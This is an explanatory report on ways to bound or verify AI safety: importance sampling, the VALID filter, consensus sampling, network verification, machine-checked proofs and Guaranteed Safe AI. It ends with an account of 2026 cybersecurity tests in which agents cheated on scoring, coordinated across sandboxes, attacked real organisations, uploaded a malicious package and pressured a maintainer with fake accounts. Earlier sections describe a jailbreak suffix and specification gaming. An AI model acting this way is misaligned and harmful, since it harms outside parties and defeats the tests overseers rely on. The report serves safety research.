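None of these studies tested a reasoning model. Angell and colleagues write that their method extends directly to reasoning models, and the formula does apply to them unchanged. But even if the judge evaluates only the final answer, the weight has to include the probability of every token in the reasoning trace, which may be thousands of tokens long.

Small differences between the two models can build up over that length. Suppose their probabilities typically differ by about 10% at each token, in either direction and independently from token to token. Some weights then become far larger than others, and a few samples dominate the estimate. At 50 tokens, a million samples would be equivalent to about 600,000 equally weighted ones. At 1,000 tokens they would be equivalent to 45, and at 2,000 to less than one. If real traces behave roughly this way,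 importance sampling would fail on traces much shorter than a typical reasoning trace, though this is inferred from the formula and nobody has measured it.

The available measurements cover a much shorter range. Yang and colleagues found that the number of samples they needed for a given accuracy rose from about 350 to 1,100 as outputs went from 10 to 50 tokens, while the number needed for direct sampling stayed roughly the same. They describe the performance as stable, and think the penalty at each token may have kept the weights from varying too much. They also warn that the weights in a sample can look steady even when the altered model has missed an important way the event can happen, as in the example with answers A and B.

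The method can in principle work for long outputs. An ideal altered model would raise the probability of every harmful output by the same factor, which would make the weights equal however long the outputs were. Angell and colleagues can also limit the build-up by having the altered model write only the first few tokens and the original write the rest, so that every later ratio is exactly 1. This suits a chat model that either refuses or complies in its opening words. But a reasoning model may decide whether to comply thousands of tokens into its trace, after reconsidering several times, and by then the altered opening may no longer affect the outcome.

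Researchers could test this by choosing a harmless event that happens in about one reasoning trace in 1,000, measuring its frequency by direct sampling, and checking whether importance sampling gives the same figure as the traces get longer. Until someone does, developers have to rely mainly on direct sampling to estimate how often a reasoning model produces a harmful output. Direct sampling also works when the model's weights are unavailable, but it needs the most samples for the rarest events, and each sample from a reasoning model takes far more computation than a short answer from the models in these studies.

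## Proved upper bounds on what a model can output

Estimates of how often a model produces rare harmful outputs assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, but attackers break that assumption. A bound proved for every possible prompt could avoid this problem. *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) develops such a bound, called "domain certification", for models that should answer only on certain topics. It is a guarantee against answers like the one in the paper's example, where a health chatbot refuses to help with tax fraud until the user adds a string of odd characters that gets around its safety training.

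### A guide model that never sees the prompt

Their method, VALID, puts a filter around an ordinary language model:

1. The general model, L, reads the prompt x and writes an answer y, which is N tokens long.
2. A small guide model, G, trained only on text about the permitted topic, calculates how likely it would be to write y. It does not see the prompt.
3. VALID releases the answer if L(y|x), the general model's probability of writing it, is at most 2^(kN) times G(y), the guide's probability. The operator chooses k, and a lower value is stricter.
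4. Otherwise the general model tries again, up to T times in total, and then VALID refuses to answer.

Let M(y|x) be the probability that the whole system returns y in response to x. Emde and colleagues prove that for every prompt x,

M(y|x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y)

If L(y|x) is more than 2^(kN) · G(y), VALID always rejects y, so M(y|x) is zero. Otherwise, the chance of writing and releasing y on any one try is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), so over T tries M(y|x) is at most T · 2^(kN) · G(y). No prompt can raise this limit, because none of its terms depend on the prompt.

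Suppose answers are 20 tokens long, and k and T are both 4. The general model's probability per token can then be, on average, at most 2^4, or 16, times the guide's. The table compares two answers, using invented probabilities.

| | Health advice | Tax-fraud advice |
|---|---|---|
| General model's average probability per token | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Guide's average probability per token | 1/8 | 1/64 |
| Ratio (limit 16) | 4 | 32 |
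| Decision | Release | Reject |
| Upper bound on M(y given x) | None (the formula gives more than 1) | 2^80 × 4 × 2^−120 = 2^−38, or about 4 in a trillion |

A prompt that makes the general model more likely to write the tax-fraud answer increases the ratio. To get that exact answer released, an attacker needs a prompt that lowers the general model's average probability to 1/4 per token. With that prompt, the model writes the answer only about once in a trillion tries.

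Emde and colleagues suggest that an operator start by deciding how often an unwanted answer is tolerable. A system that handles ten requests per second receives about 315 million a year, so one unwanted answer a year corresponds to a probability of about 3 in a billion, which they round to 10^−9.

### What the guarantee costs in refused answers

The team tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. The general models had two billion weights for the first two topics and eight billion for medicine. The guides had 34 million to 184 million weights. The unwanted texts included film reviews, the Bible and answers to general-knowledge questions.

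When the team set k so that VALID wrongly refused 10% of permitted answers, the bound was below 10^−10 for at least 95% of the unwanted answers on every topic. On medical questions, the typical bound was about 24 orders of magnitude below the unfiltered model's probability of giving the same answer after an ordinary prompt.

A certificate for a whole set of unwanted answers is limited by the weakest bound in the set, so it requires refusing more permitted answers. In the medical test, keeping the probability of each unwanted answer below 10^−5 with a single try meant refusing 15% of permitted answers. Allowing five tries roughly halved the refusals, except at the strictest settings, and made the bound only five times weaker.

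The team also measured how much the filter lowered accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research. A question counted as correct only if the general model chose the right option and VALID accepted the reference answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a filter to 66.7% with a limit of 10^−5 and 47.7% with a limit of 10^−10. An operator who used the 10^−9 limit from the earlier example would therefore lose perhaps a third of the correct answers.

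Results were much worse on medical and related questions from MMLU, the general exam. The model scored 14.1% with a limit of 10^−10, and only 37.1% even with a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. It scored 65% at a looser setting. The guide was trained on PubMedQA and assigned low probabilities to many of the exam answers. In practice, the permitted topic is whatever resembles the guide's training text, so an operator has to collect text that covers everything users may legitimately ask.

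Because the guide does not see the prompt, VALID can also release an answer that is bad for that prompt but would be fine for another. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year" when someone asks how often to shower. A small guide may give similar probabilities to two sentences with opposite meanings, so the method can keep a medical chatbot on topic without making its advice correct.

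The guide contains no knowledge of tax fraud, but the operator doesn't use it alone to answer questions because it is much less capable than the general model. On an artificial sorting task, a model trained like the guide produced valid output 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model.

### A limit on each string is not a limit on the total

The certificate limits the probability of each exact string, but a harmful answer can be worded in a huge number of ways. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the bounds over all unwanted strings is intractable, because there are too many and nobody can define the set precisely. They use the highest bound in a finite test set instead. In the example of ten requests per second, any particular unwanted answer would appear at most about once a year on average, but a thousand different ones could together appear a thousand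 times a year without violating the certificate.

Suppose the tax-fraud advice in the table could use any of four suitable tokens at each of its 20 positions, which gives 4^20, or about a trillion, wordings. Suppose also that an attacker gets the general model to choose evenly among the four tokens at each position. The model then gives each token a probability of 1/4, exactly 16 times the guide's, so VALID releases every wording. The attacker gets tax-fraud advice every time, even though each wording has a probability of less than one in a trillion and the theorem still holds.

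Real sentences don't have four equally good choices at every token, so an attack would be harder in practice. But the example shows why a tiny bound on each string is weak evidence of safety. Even if an unfiltered model always complied with a harmful request, with an average probability per token of 1/2, it would give a particular 100-token answer a probability of only about 10^−30.

The total can be limited if the permitted ratio is a number C that does not grow with length. The probability of releasing any unwanted text is then at most C · T times the probability that the guide produces unwanted text, which testers could estimate once for all prompts. However, the ratio also grows with length for permitted answers. For the 20-token health answer in the table it is 4^20, so C would have to be about a trillion to allow that answer. The bound would then be useful only if the guide produced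 unwanted text far less than once in a trillion outputs, which is too rare to check by direct sampling.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, limit the total by comparing several models. The operator assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The method picks a model at random, has it write an answer, and calculates every model's probability of writing the same answer. It releases the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these, divided by the average of them all, so an answer that only one model is likely to write rarely gets through. After R failed rounds, the method refuses. For any set of unwanted outputs,

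Probability of an unwanted output ≤ R × average probability under the s safest models

If R is 10 and two of three models would each write malicious code once in a million answers, the limit is one in 100,000, however the third model behaves. This holds even if nobody has defined "malicious".

The limit still depends on the prompt, because all the models see it. A jailbreak that works on every model raises the probabilities on the right-hand side, so the method is better suited to a hidden fault in one model. It also needs models that are likely to write the same text, and Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little. Long reasoning traces would probably overlap even less, since small differences between models multiply at each token. The experiments covered only artificial distributions and images. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI*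 (2025), argues that consensus sampling is not robust or practical enough to deploy, and proposes a version that tries to identify the unsafe models.

Researchers have also calculated bounds for one prompt at a time, but the results so far mostly prove that a model is unsafe. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) searches for likely harmful outputs and proves a lower bound on the total probability of harm. *BEAVER* (2025) counts a prompt as risky if the probability of an unwanted output exceeds a threshold. It certified that at least 46% of a set of adversarial coding prompts were risky for Llama-3.3-70B. It is easier to prove a model unsafe than safe because adding up the probabilities of a few harmful outputs is enough, while an upper bound has to account for almost everything else the model might write.

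### Reasoning traces and actions

Emde and colleagues did not test a reasoning model, but their theorem can cover the final answer of one. An operator can treat the reasoning trace as part of the prompt and filter only the text that follows it. The bound holds for every prompt, so it holds whatever the trace contains. The filter might refuse more often, because a model that has just worked out an answer often gives it a probability near 1, which raises the ratio of the model's probability to the guide's.

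This leaves the trace unrestricted, which is a problem if users can read it or the model can use tools while reasoning. VALID could filter the trace too, but a trace of several thousand tokens has so many possible wordings that a limit on each one would be almost meaningless.

The text of an agent's action is a poor guide to the harm it does. The same delete command may clear a temporary folder or destroy a company's records, and the two cases can't be distinguished without the context. A series of permitted commands can also add up to a harmful result. If the operator can list the forbidden commands in advance, summing the probabilities of the unwanted strings becomes manageable, but blocking those commands is simpler and reduces their probability to zero.

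### Proofs from a network's weights

VALID's proof is about the filter, so it holds for a general model of any size. Neural network verification instead analyses the network's weights to prove that every input in a given region leads to an acceptable output. A typical property to prove is that changing each pixel of a photograph by at most 1/255 of its range never changes the label the network assigns.

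Verifiers usually start with the range of each input and calculate the range of every neuron, layer by layer. These ranges can be too wide because the calculation ignores how values depend on each other. If x lies between −1 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but subtracting one range from the other gives −2 to 2. Splitting the input range at zero and calculating each half separately narrows the result to −1 to 1. Good verifiers track many of these dependencies and split the problem where necessary, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. As *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes, the general problem is NP-hard, so verifiers for large networks usually can't prove every true property.

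Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results of the annual competition for these methods in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The best of 13 tools settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding agent. The table shows some of the networks.

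| Network | Weights | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to some or all pixels do not change the label |
| Two vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to the pixels do not change the label |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | The turn advice is acceptable over given ranges of five inputs |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class |

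The transformers, which use the same basic design as language models, had only two or three layers because their designers knew that larger ones would be hard to verify. For the sentence classifier, a separate language model first turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the small network that takes those numbers as input.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks in 2025. The competition has since grown to 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, but its largest network, VGG16, comes from a 2022 benchmark. One obstacle to verifying larger networks is memory, because standard methods have to fit the weights and the bounds on a single processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin,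 2026) adapts techniques from model training to spread the work over several processors.

The verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample, though the winner did so only once. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but the network runs with rounding, so a result very close to the boundary may depend on the software and hardware.

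### Compact proofs for very small transformers

Most of these properties concern small changes around one input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) instead proves how accurate a model is over all its possible inputs. The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are 64^4, or about 17 million, possible inputs, few enough to test them all. The researchers wanted to find out whether understanding how the model works would allow a shorter proof.

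The team found that the models give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, then copy the number with the most attention. The table compares proofs based on this explanation with testing every input.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Test every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Test only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
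| Also replace repeated calculations with worst-case limits | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof works because, in a model this simple, correct answers on certain inputs with at most three different numbers guarantee correct answers on mixtures of those inputs. The shortest proof needs fewer checks because it assumes the worst about parts of the calculation. Without one of the team's tricks for limiting the resulting error, it proved an accuracy of only 34.9%. The models are equally accurate in every row, so the lower figures reflect weaker proofs.

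Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation of worst-case errors as the main obstacle to proving bounds for larger models. When they simplified several of the model's matrices separately, each error was small. But without knowing how the errors would combine, they had to assume the worst combination, which was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice. In a proof about a model with dozens of layers, the worst-case errors would build up over many more steps.

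Later work has not closed the gap. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two follow-up studies but presents compact proofs mainly as a way to test explanations of a model, since a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, October 2026) still describes rigorous reasoning about general-purpose transformers as an open question. It proposes translating transformers into weighted automata, which are simpler mathematical machines for which verification methods already exist.

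### Why large reasoning models remain out of reach

Size is the most obvious difficulty. The model in the VALID experiments has eight billion weights, 58 times as many as VGG16 and about a million times as many as the transformers that Gross and colleagues studied. Leading reasoning models are even larger.

Reasoning makes the problem harder even for a small model. An image classifier runs once per picture, but a reasoning model runs once for every token it generates. If one token in ten had two plausible options, a 1,000-token trace could take 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. A verifier would have to cover all of these paths together, with limits that are still tight enough to prove something.

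A proof also needs a specification. "Picks the largest of four numbers" is exact, but nobody has written a formula that separates harmful advice from harmless advice. VALID instead uses resemblance to the guide's training text, which is precise enough for a theorem but only roughly matches what the operator wants. When the task is to write a program or a mathematical proof, an exact specification is often available, and verifying the result is usually easier than verifying the model that wrote it.

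## Checking the result by machine instead of predicting the search

Checking one finished result is easier than proving a limit on everything a reasoning model might write, because the path that led to the result doesn't matter. If a model looks for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21, a user can check the answer of 3 and 7 with one addition and one multiplication, even though nobody can predict which pairs the model will try. For mathematical proofs and many programs, a small piece of software can do the checking. Users then have to trust that software and the statement of the task, but not the model.

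With a reliable checker, the model can keep trying until a result passes, so the relevant score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model succeeded on one attempt in ten and its attempts were independent, 44 attempts would include at least one success 99% of the time. Real attempts tend to fail together, as they did on Humanity's First Exam, so a model may never solve a hard task. The user then has no result, which is usually better than a wrong one.

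### How a proof checker works

Lean and Rocq are proof assistants, which are programming languages for stating theorems and writing proofs. Each has a kernel, a small program that applies fixed rules of logic. The proof assistant expands every proof into elementary steps. The kernel then checks that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

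Lean's mathematical library defines a number as even if it equals some number added to itself. To prove that the sum of two even numbers a = r + r and b = s + s is even, the proof has to supply a number that gives a + b when added to itself, and show that it does. That number is r + s, and the kernel confirms that (r + s) + (r + s) equals (r + r) + (s + s). If the proof supplied r × s instead, the two sides would not match and the proof would fail.

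The kernel applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. For this reason, Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models. It doesn't matter if a model makes things up, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. A rejection shows only that this proof is wrong, and the theorem may still be true. Rice's theorem still limits the search for proofs about programs, but not the checking of an existing proof.

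People used to write such proofs by hand. The Rocq proof of the four-colour theorem, finished in 2005, has about 60,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). In 2026, Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days (Anthropic, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, 2026). The proof adds no axioms to Lean's standard three and leaves no step unfinished. Readers of any Lean proof should check both points, because Lean lets a writer assume new axioms or leave a placeholder for a missing step.

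### Proofs for 123 software libraries

A theorem can also be about a program. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025), an effort few software projects could afford.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a much larger project, in which Claude wrote the proofs. Anthropic and the startup Theorem worked on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzz testing, which runs software on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a short program that passes the input to the library.

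The researchers turned these tests into theorems. A fuzz test shows only that a program did not fail on the inputs tried, while the theorem covers all inputs under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover a noticeable share of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports the property proved for these entry points: the program exits normally, without a crash, a failed internal check or a memory-safety error, such as writing past the end of the space reserved for some data. Attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a computer, and the theorem also covers the inputs they choose deliberately.

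The proofs are about the compiled program, the instructions the chip executes, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate them. They total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project. A program with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction.

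In the 1970s, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people would never trust proofs about programs as mathematicians trust theorems, because the proofs would be so long and dull that nobody would read them and find the mistakes. A proof checker largely answers this objection because it checks every line. The objection still applies to whatever people have to read themselves, above all the statement of the theorem. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, attributes the new enthusiasm for verification mainly to AI coding, because agents write programs that nobody fully understands and also make the proofs easier to produce.

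Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Attempting a proof is a good way to expose such bugs because the proof has to cover every case, including combinations that random inputs almost never produce. If the program fails in one of those cases, the theorem is false and can't be proved until someone fixes the code. The proof then applies only to the repaired version, so anyone still running the old one has no guarantee.

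### Comparison with seL4

The comparison with 20 person-years overstates the progress, because the theorems differ in strength. The seL4 proof shows that the code meets a detailed specification, while most of the library proofs show only that the program doesn't crash. A decompression library that always returned an empty file could meet that standard. Keles (2026) warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean many different things by "formally verified".

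In one of the project's stronger results, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. In another, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that the interpreter matches a formal description of Python's behavior. The researchers then ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both this interpreter and CPython, the usual one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known edge cases. This testing was useful even after the proof, because the proof could not show that the formal description matched CPython.

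The library proofs also depend on a model of the machine. They cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a chip design much less common than the x86 design used in most PCs and servers. Compiling the same library for x86 produces different instructions, so the proofs do not apply there. The proofs also do not cover programs that run several threads at once, libraries loaded while a program is running, or hardware that malfunctions.

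This project covers only RISC-V, but the method can work for other instruction sets. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the complete execution of an x86 program under Linux. Zellic, a security company, believes it is the first such proof published. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, and Zellic combined AI models with guidance from human experts.

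In *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) had agents prove 22 theorems about parts of a widely used decompression library. Over 1,595 sessions, the agents wrote the proofs and Rocq checked them. People kept control of the theorem statements by approving any change to the specifications. The work exposed a fault in how the library handles an empty input. The theorems cover what the functions compute as well as memory safety, but they establish only "partial correctness", which means that the result is right if the function finishes, so they don't rule out a function that runs forever.

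### When the specification is wrong

A checker tests a result against the specification, so a result can pass without being what the specification's author wanted. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and specifies only that the output must be in order. A program that always returns the empty list meets this specification, since an empty list has no elements out of order. If the author added that the output must contain the same values as the input, but ignored repetition, a program that turned 3, 1, 3 into 1, 3 would still pass. A correct specification requires the output to be in order and to contain each value exactly as many times as the input does.

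A human programmer would be unlikely to submit the empty-list program. A reasoning model might, because training rewards whatever passes the check, and the trivial program is the easiest to prove correct. But proofs are much harder to cheat than tests. A program that stores the expected answers to 20 test cases passes all 20, while a proof has to cover every input. David Dalrymple, then the director of a British research programme on verification, makes this point in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Covering every input does not help, however, if the specification is too weak.

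The risk grows when a model writes the specification as well as the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a software package into Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but point out that such a run doesn't prove the code correct. The proof covers only the Lean version, which may differ from the original, and only the properties the model chose to state. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying specifications need expert attention, but the sorting example shows they are right.

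Some software also remains outside the proof. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer ran fuzz tests on a version of zlib verified in Lean and found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that executes Lean programs, which the theorem did not cover. After Lean accepted proofs about parts of SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly, the Ethereum Foundation listed what readers still have to trust, including the formal description of the chip, the tools that translated this description and the code into Lean, and the theorem statements and axioms.

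### Costs and actions during the search

A checker doesn't limit how long the search takes. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem produced about 6 billion tokens, and nobody could have guaranteed beforehand that they would succeed. Each time developers change their software, the theorem about the old version doesn't cover the new one, so they have to repair the proof or accept that part of the program has none. Cheap AI labour makes repairs easier, but rechecking hundreds of thousands of lines takes computing time.

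A checker examines only the file an agent hands over, so it also doesn't protect against what the agent does while searching. The agent could delete someone's data, rent expensive computers or, like agents in the cybersecurity tests of 2026, break into somebody else's system, and its proof would be just as valid. The operator has to prevent such actions by other means, such as running the agent on a machine without a network connection.

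Checking the result by machine works best when only the result matters and someone can specify it exactly. A software library or a theorem can meet both conditions. An agent that negotiates a contract, orders medicine or runs a water treatment plant affects the world with every step, and a checker would need information about those effects.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose extending verification to such systems. The 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their approach has three components:

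- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Suppose an AI system controls the valve on a 1,000-litre tank of chemicals. A sensor accurate to within 15 litres reads 900 litres. When the valve is open, between 0 and 10 litres flow in each minute. These facts are the world model, and the specification is that the tank must never overflow. If the AI proposes opening the valve for eight minutes, the tank will contain at most 915 + 80 = 995 litres, so the verifier accepts the plan. Opening it for nine minutes could bring the total to 1,005 litres, so the verifier rejects that plan, even though it would usually not cause an overflow.

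The model in this example only sets limits on the flow and doesn't predict it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. It may be impossible to build an accurate model of human behaviour that anyone can understand, but a model can list what a person might do, and the plan must then be safe in every case.

The verifier also doesn't need to analyse the AI's neural network, because it can check each plan separately, however the AI arrived at it. This avoids most of the difficulties of proving limits on the model's own output. For a machine that runs continuously, the evidence can be a "certificate" that is hard to find but easier to check. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of a system. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting state, the system is stable, much as a ball in a bowl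 settles at the bottom if it keeps losing height. An AI can search for a suitable function, and a smaller program can check that the number falls as required.

The guarantee might be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. Either kind depends on the world model being accurate. The tank will not overflow as long as the sensor error stays within 15 litres and the flow within 10 litres a minute. If a burst pipe doubles the flow, the guarantee no longer applies.

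The main argument for the approach is that tests cannot provide this kind of assurance. Testers may miss a serious failure, and someone could deliberately hide one so that it is cryptographically hard to detect. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety training within a day of its release. An AI may also change the world it operates in, so that earlier test results no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues draw a comparison with bridges, about a quarter of which collapsed within a decade when built in the 1870s, before better theory reduced the rate to under 0.4% per decade. They want developers to have to show that highly capable systems are safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do.

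### Whether anyone can model the world well enough

Andrew Dickson objected in the 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. The gap is small for a program, but Dickson argued that the threats people fear most involve systems far too complex to model. Proving that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, would require an accurate model of the human body and detailed measurements of its starting state. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* partly concedes this, noting that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn from data.

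The paper's first reply to this kind of objection is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps according to the model, then

Probability that the plan is safe in reality ≥ (1 − ε)^n

Small error probabilities add up over a plan, as they do for agents that can fail at any step. A 99% guarantee for a 1,000-step plan requires ε, the chance that the model is wrong at a given step, to be about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 300,000 independent steps with no model errors. The proof is exact, but its value in the physical world still depends on a statistical bound, which is the kind of guarantee it was meant to replace.

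Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI capable of endangering humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if it can predict the world well enough to do that, world models accurate enough for verification must be possible. This doesn't follow, because someone who wants to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to rule out harm in every outcome the model allows. An AI's knowledge of the world may also be spread across billions of weights, in a form that no verifier can use.

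Their third reply is more convincing. Every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit, so other people can check them. In the tank example, an engineer could see the limit of 10 litres a minute and ask what happens if a pipe bursts. A test record doesn't list its assumptions. But a guarantee with explicit assumptions may still not be useful. If the model allows for everything that might go wrong, the verifier may reject almost every plan, much as the VALID filter rejected many good answers at its strictest settings.

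Specifying harm may be even harder than modelling the world. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers would need a formal definition of harm and a model detailed enough to predict the consequences of each piece of advice. Forbidding advice that the AI itself believes to be harmful would instead require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest using simpler substitutes where they exist, but a plan can satisfy a substitute and still do harm.

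Engineers routinely write specifications for narrow tasks. They already prove that robots avoid collisions under stated conditions and that controllers keep machines within a safe range. The approach is therefore more plausible for an AI with one job in a well-understood setting than for a general assistant.

### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds this work through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that started in mid-2024 and will finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple led it until 2026, when Nora Ammann took over. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in the physical economy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety.

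Both parts of the plan have changed. In November 2025, the programme dropped a competition for teams to develop specialised AI for the task because Dalrymple expected general-purpose models to acquire most of the necessary abilities soon. Ammann writes that the £18 million set aside for the competition went to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents build models and proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI.

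The programme also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, says AI had advanced faster than expected and the most urgent need was now in computer security. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited teams either to build and verify security-critical software or to attack it. The change moves the programme to an area where Dickson's objection is weakest, because a chip's instruction set is far easier to describe accurately than a city or a human body.

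Earlier evidence suggests that verified software holds up outside a proof assistant. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in November 2025 was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

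Some of the work on physical systems continues. A team led by the startup HASH has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients. It is now working with industrial partners to test AI tools based on those models. Ammann still lists energy grids, transport and medical devices as later targets, but expects to keep revising estimates of what the tools can do.

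## Misbehaviour that testing did not predict: the cybersecurity tests of 2026

A proof checker examines an agent's result, but someone still has to anticipate what the agent might do while producing it. Developers mostly rely on testing for this. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests that should not have affected anyone outside the tests. Earlier testing had given little warning. Investigators then reran one of the incidents many times to measure how often the models would repeat the behaviour.

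### What the testers had assumed

OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, computing environments meant to isolate each agent. Between 7 and 13 July the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the agents' conduct for METR during six days at OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary of the report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it.

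Separate sandboxes should have made the runs independent of each other. The rule of three and most other statistical bounds require this independence, so the sandboxes' failure to provide it undermined the measurements as well as the security of the test.

Anthropic's incidents began with a different mistake, a misconfiguration that left internet access open during capture-the-flag exercises, although the prompts said there was none. In these exercises, an agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, from a target machine. Anthropic found four incidents, covering seven runs by four models. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target.

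On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misconduct by the models, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. In September the company withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the tool results one at a time, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to interpret them as signs of a real system. A third model originally stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, but it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

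The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. AISI discovered the misbehaviour on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the person who runs the project to accept it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

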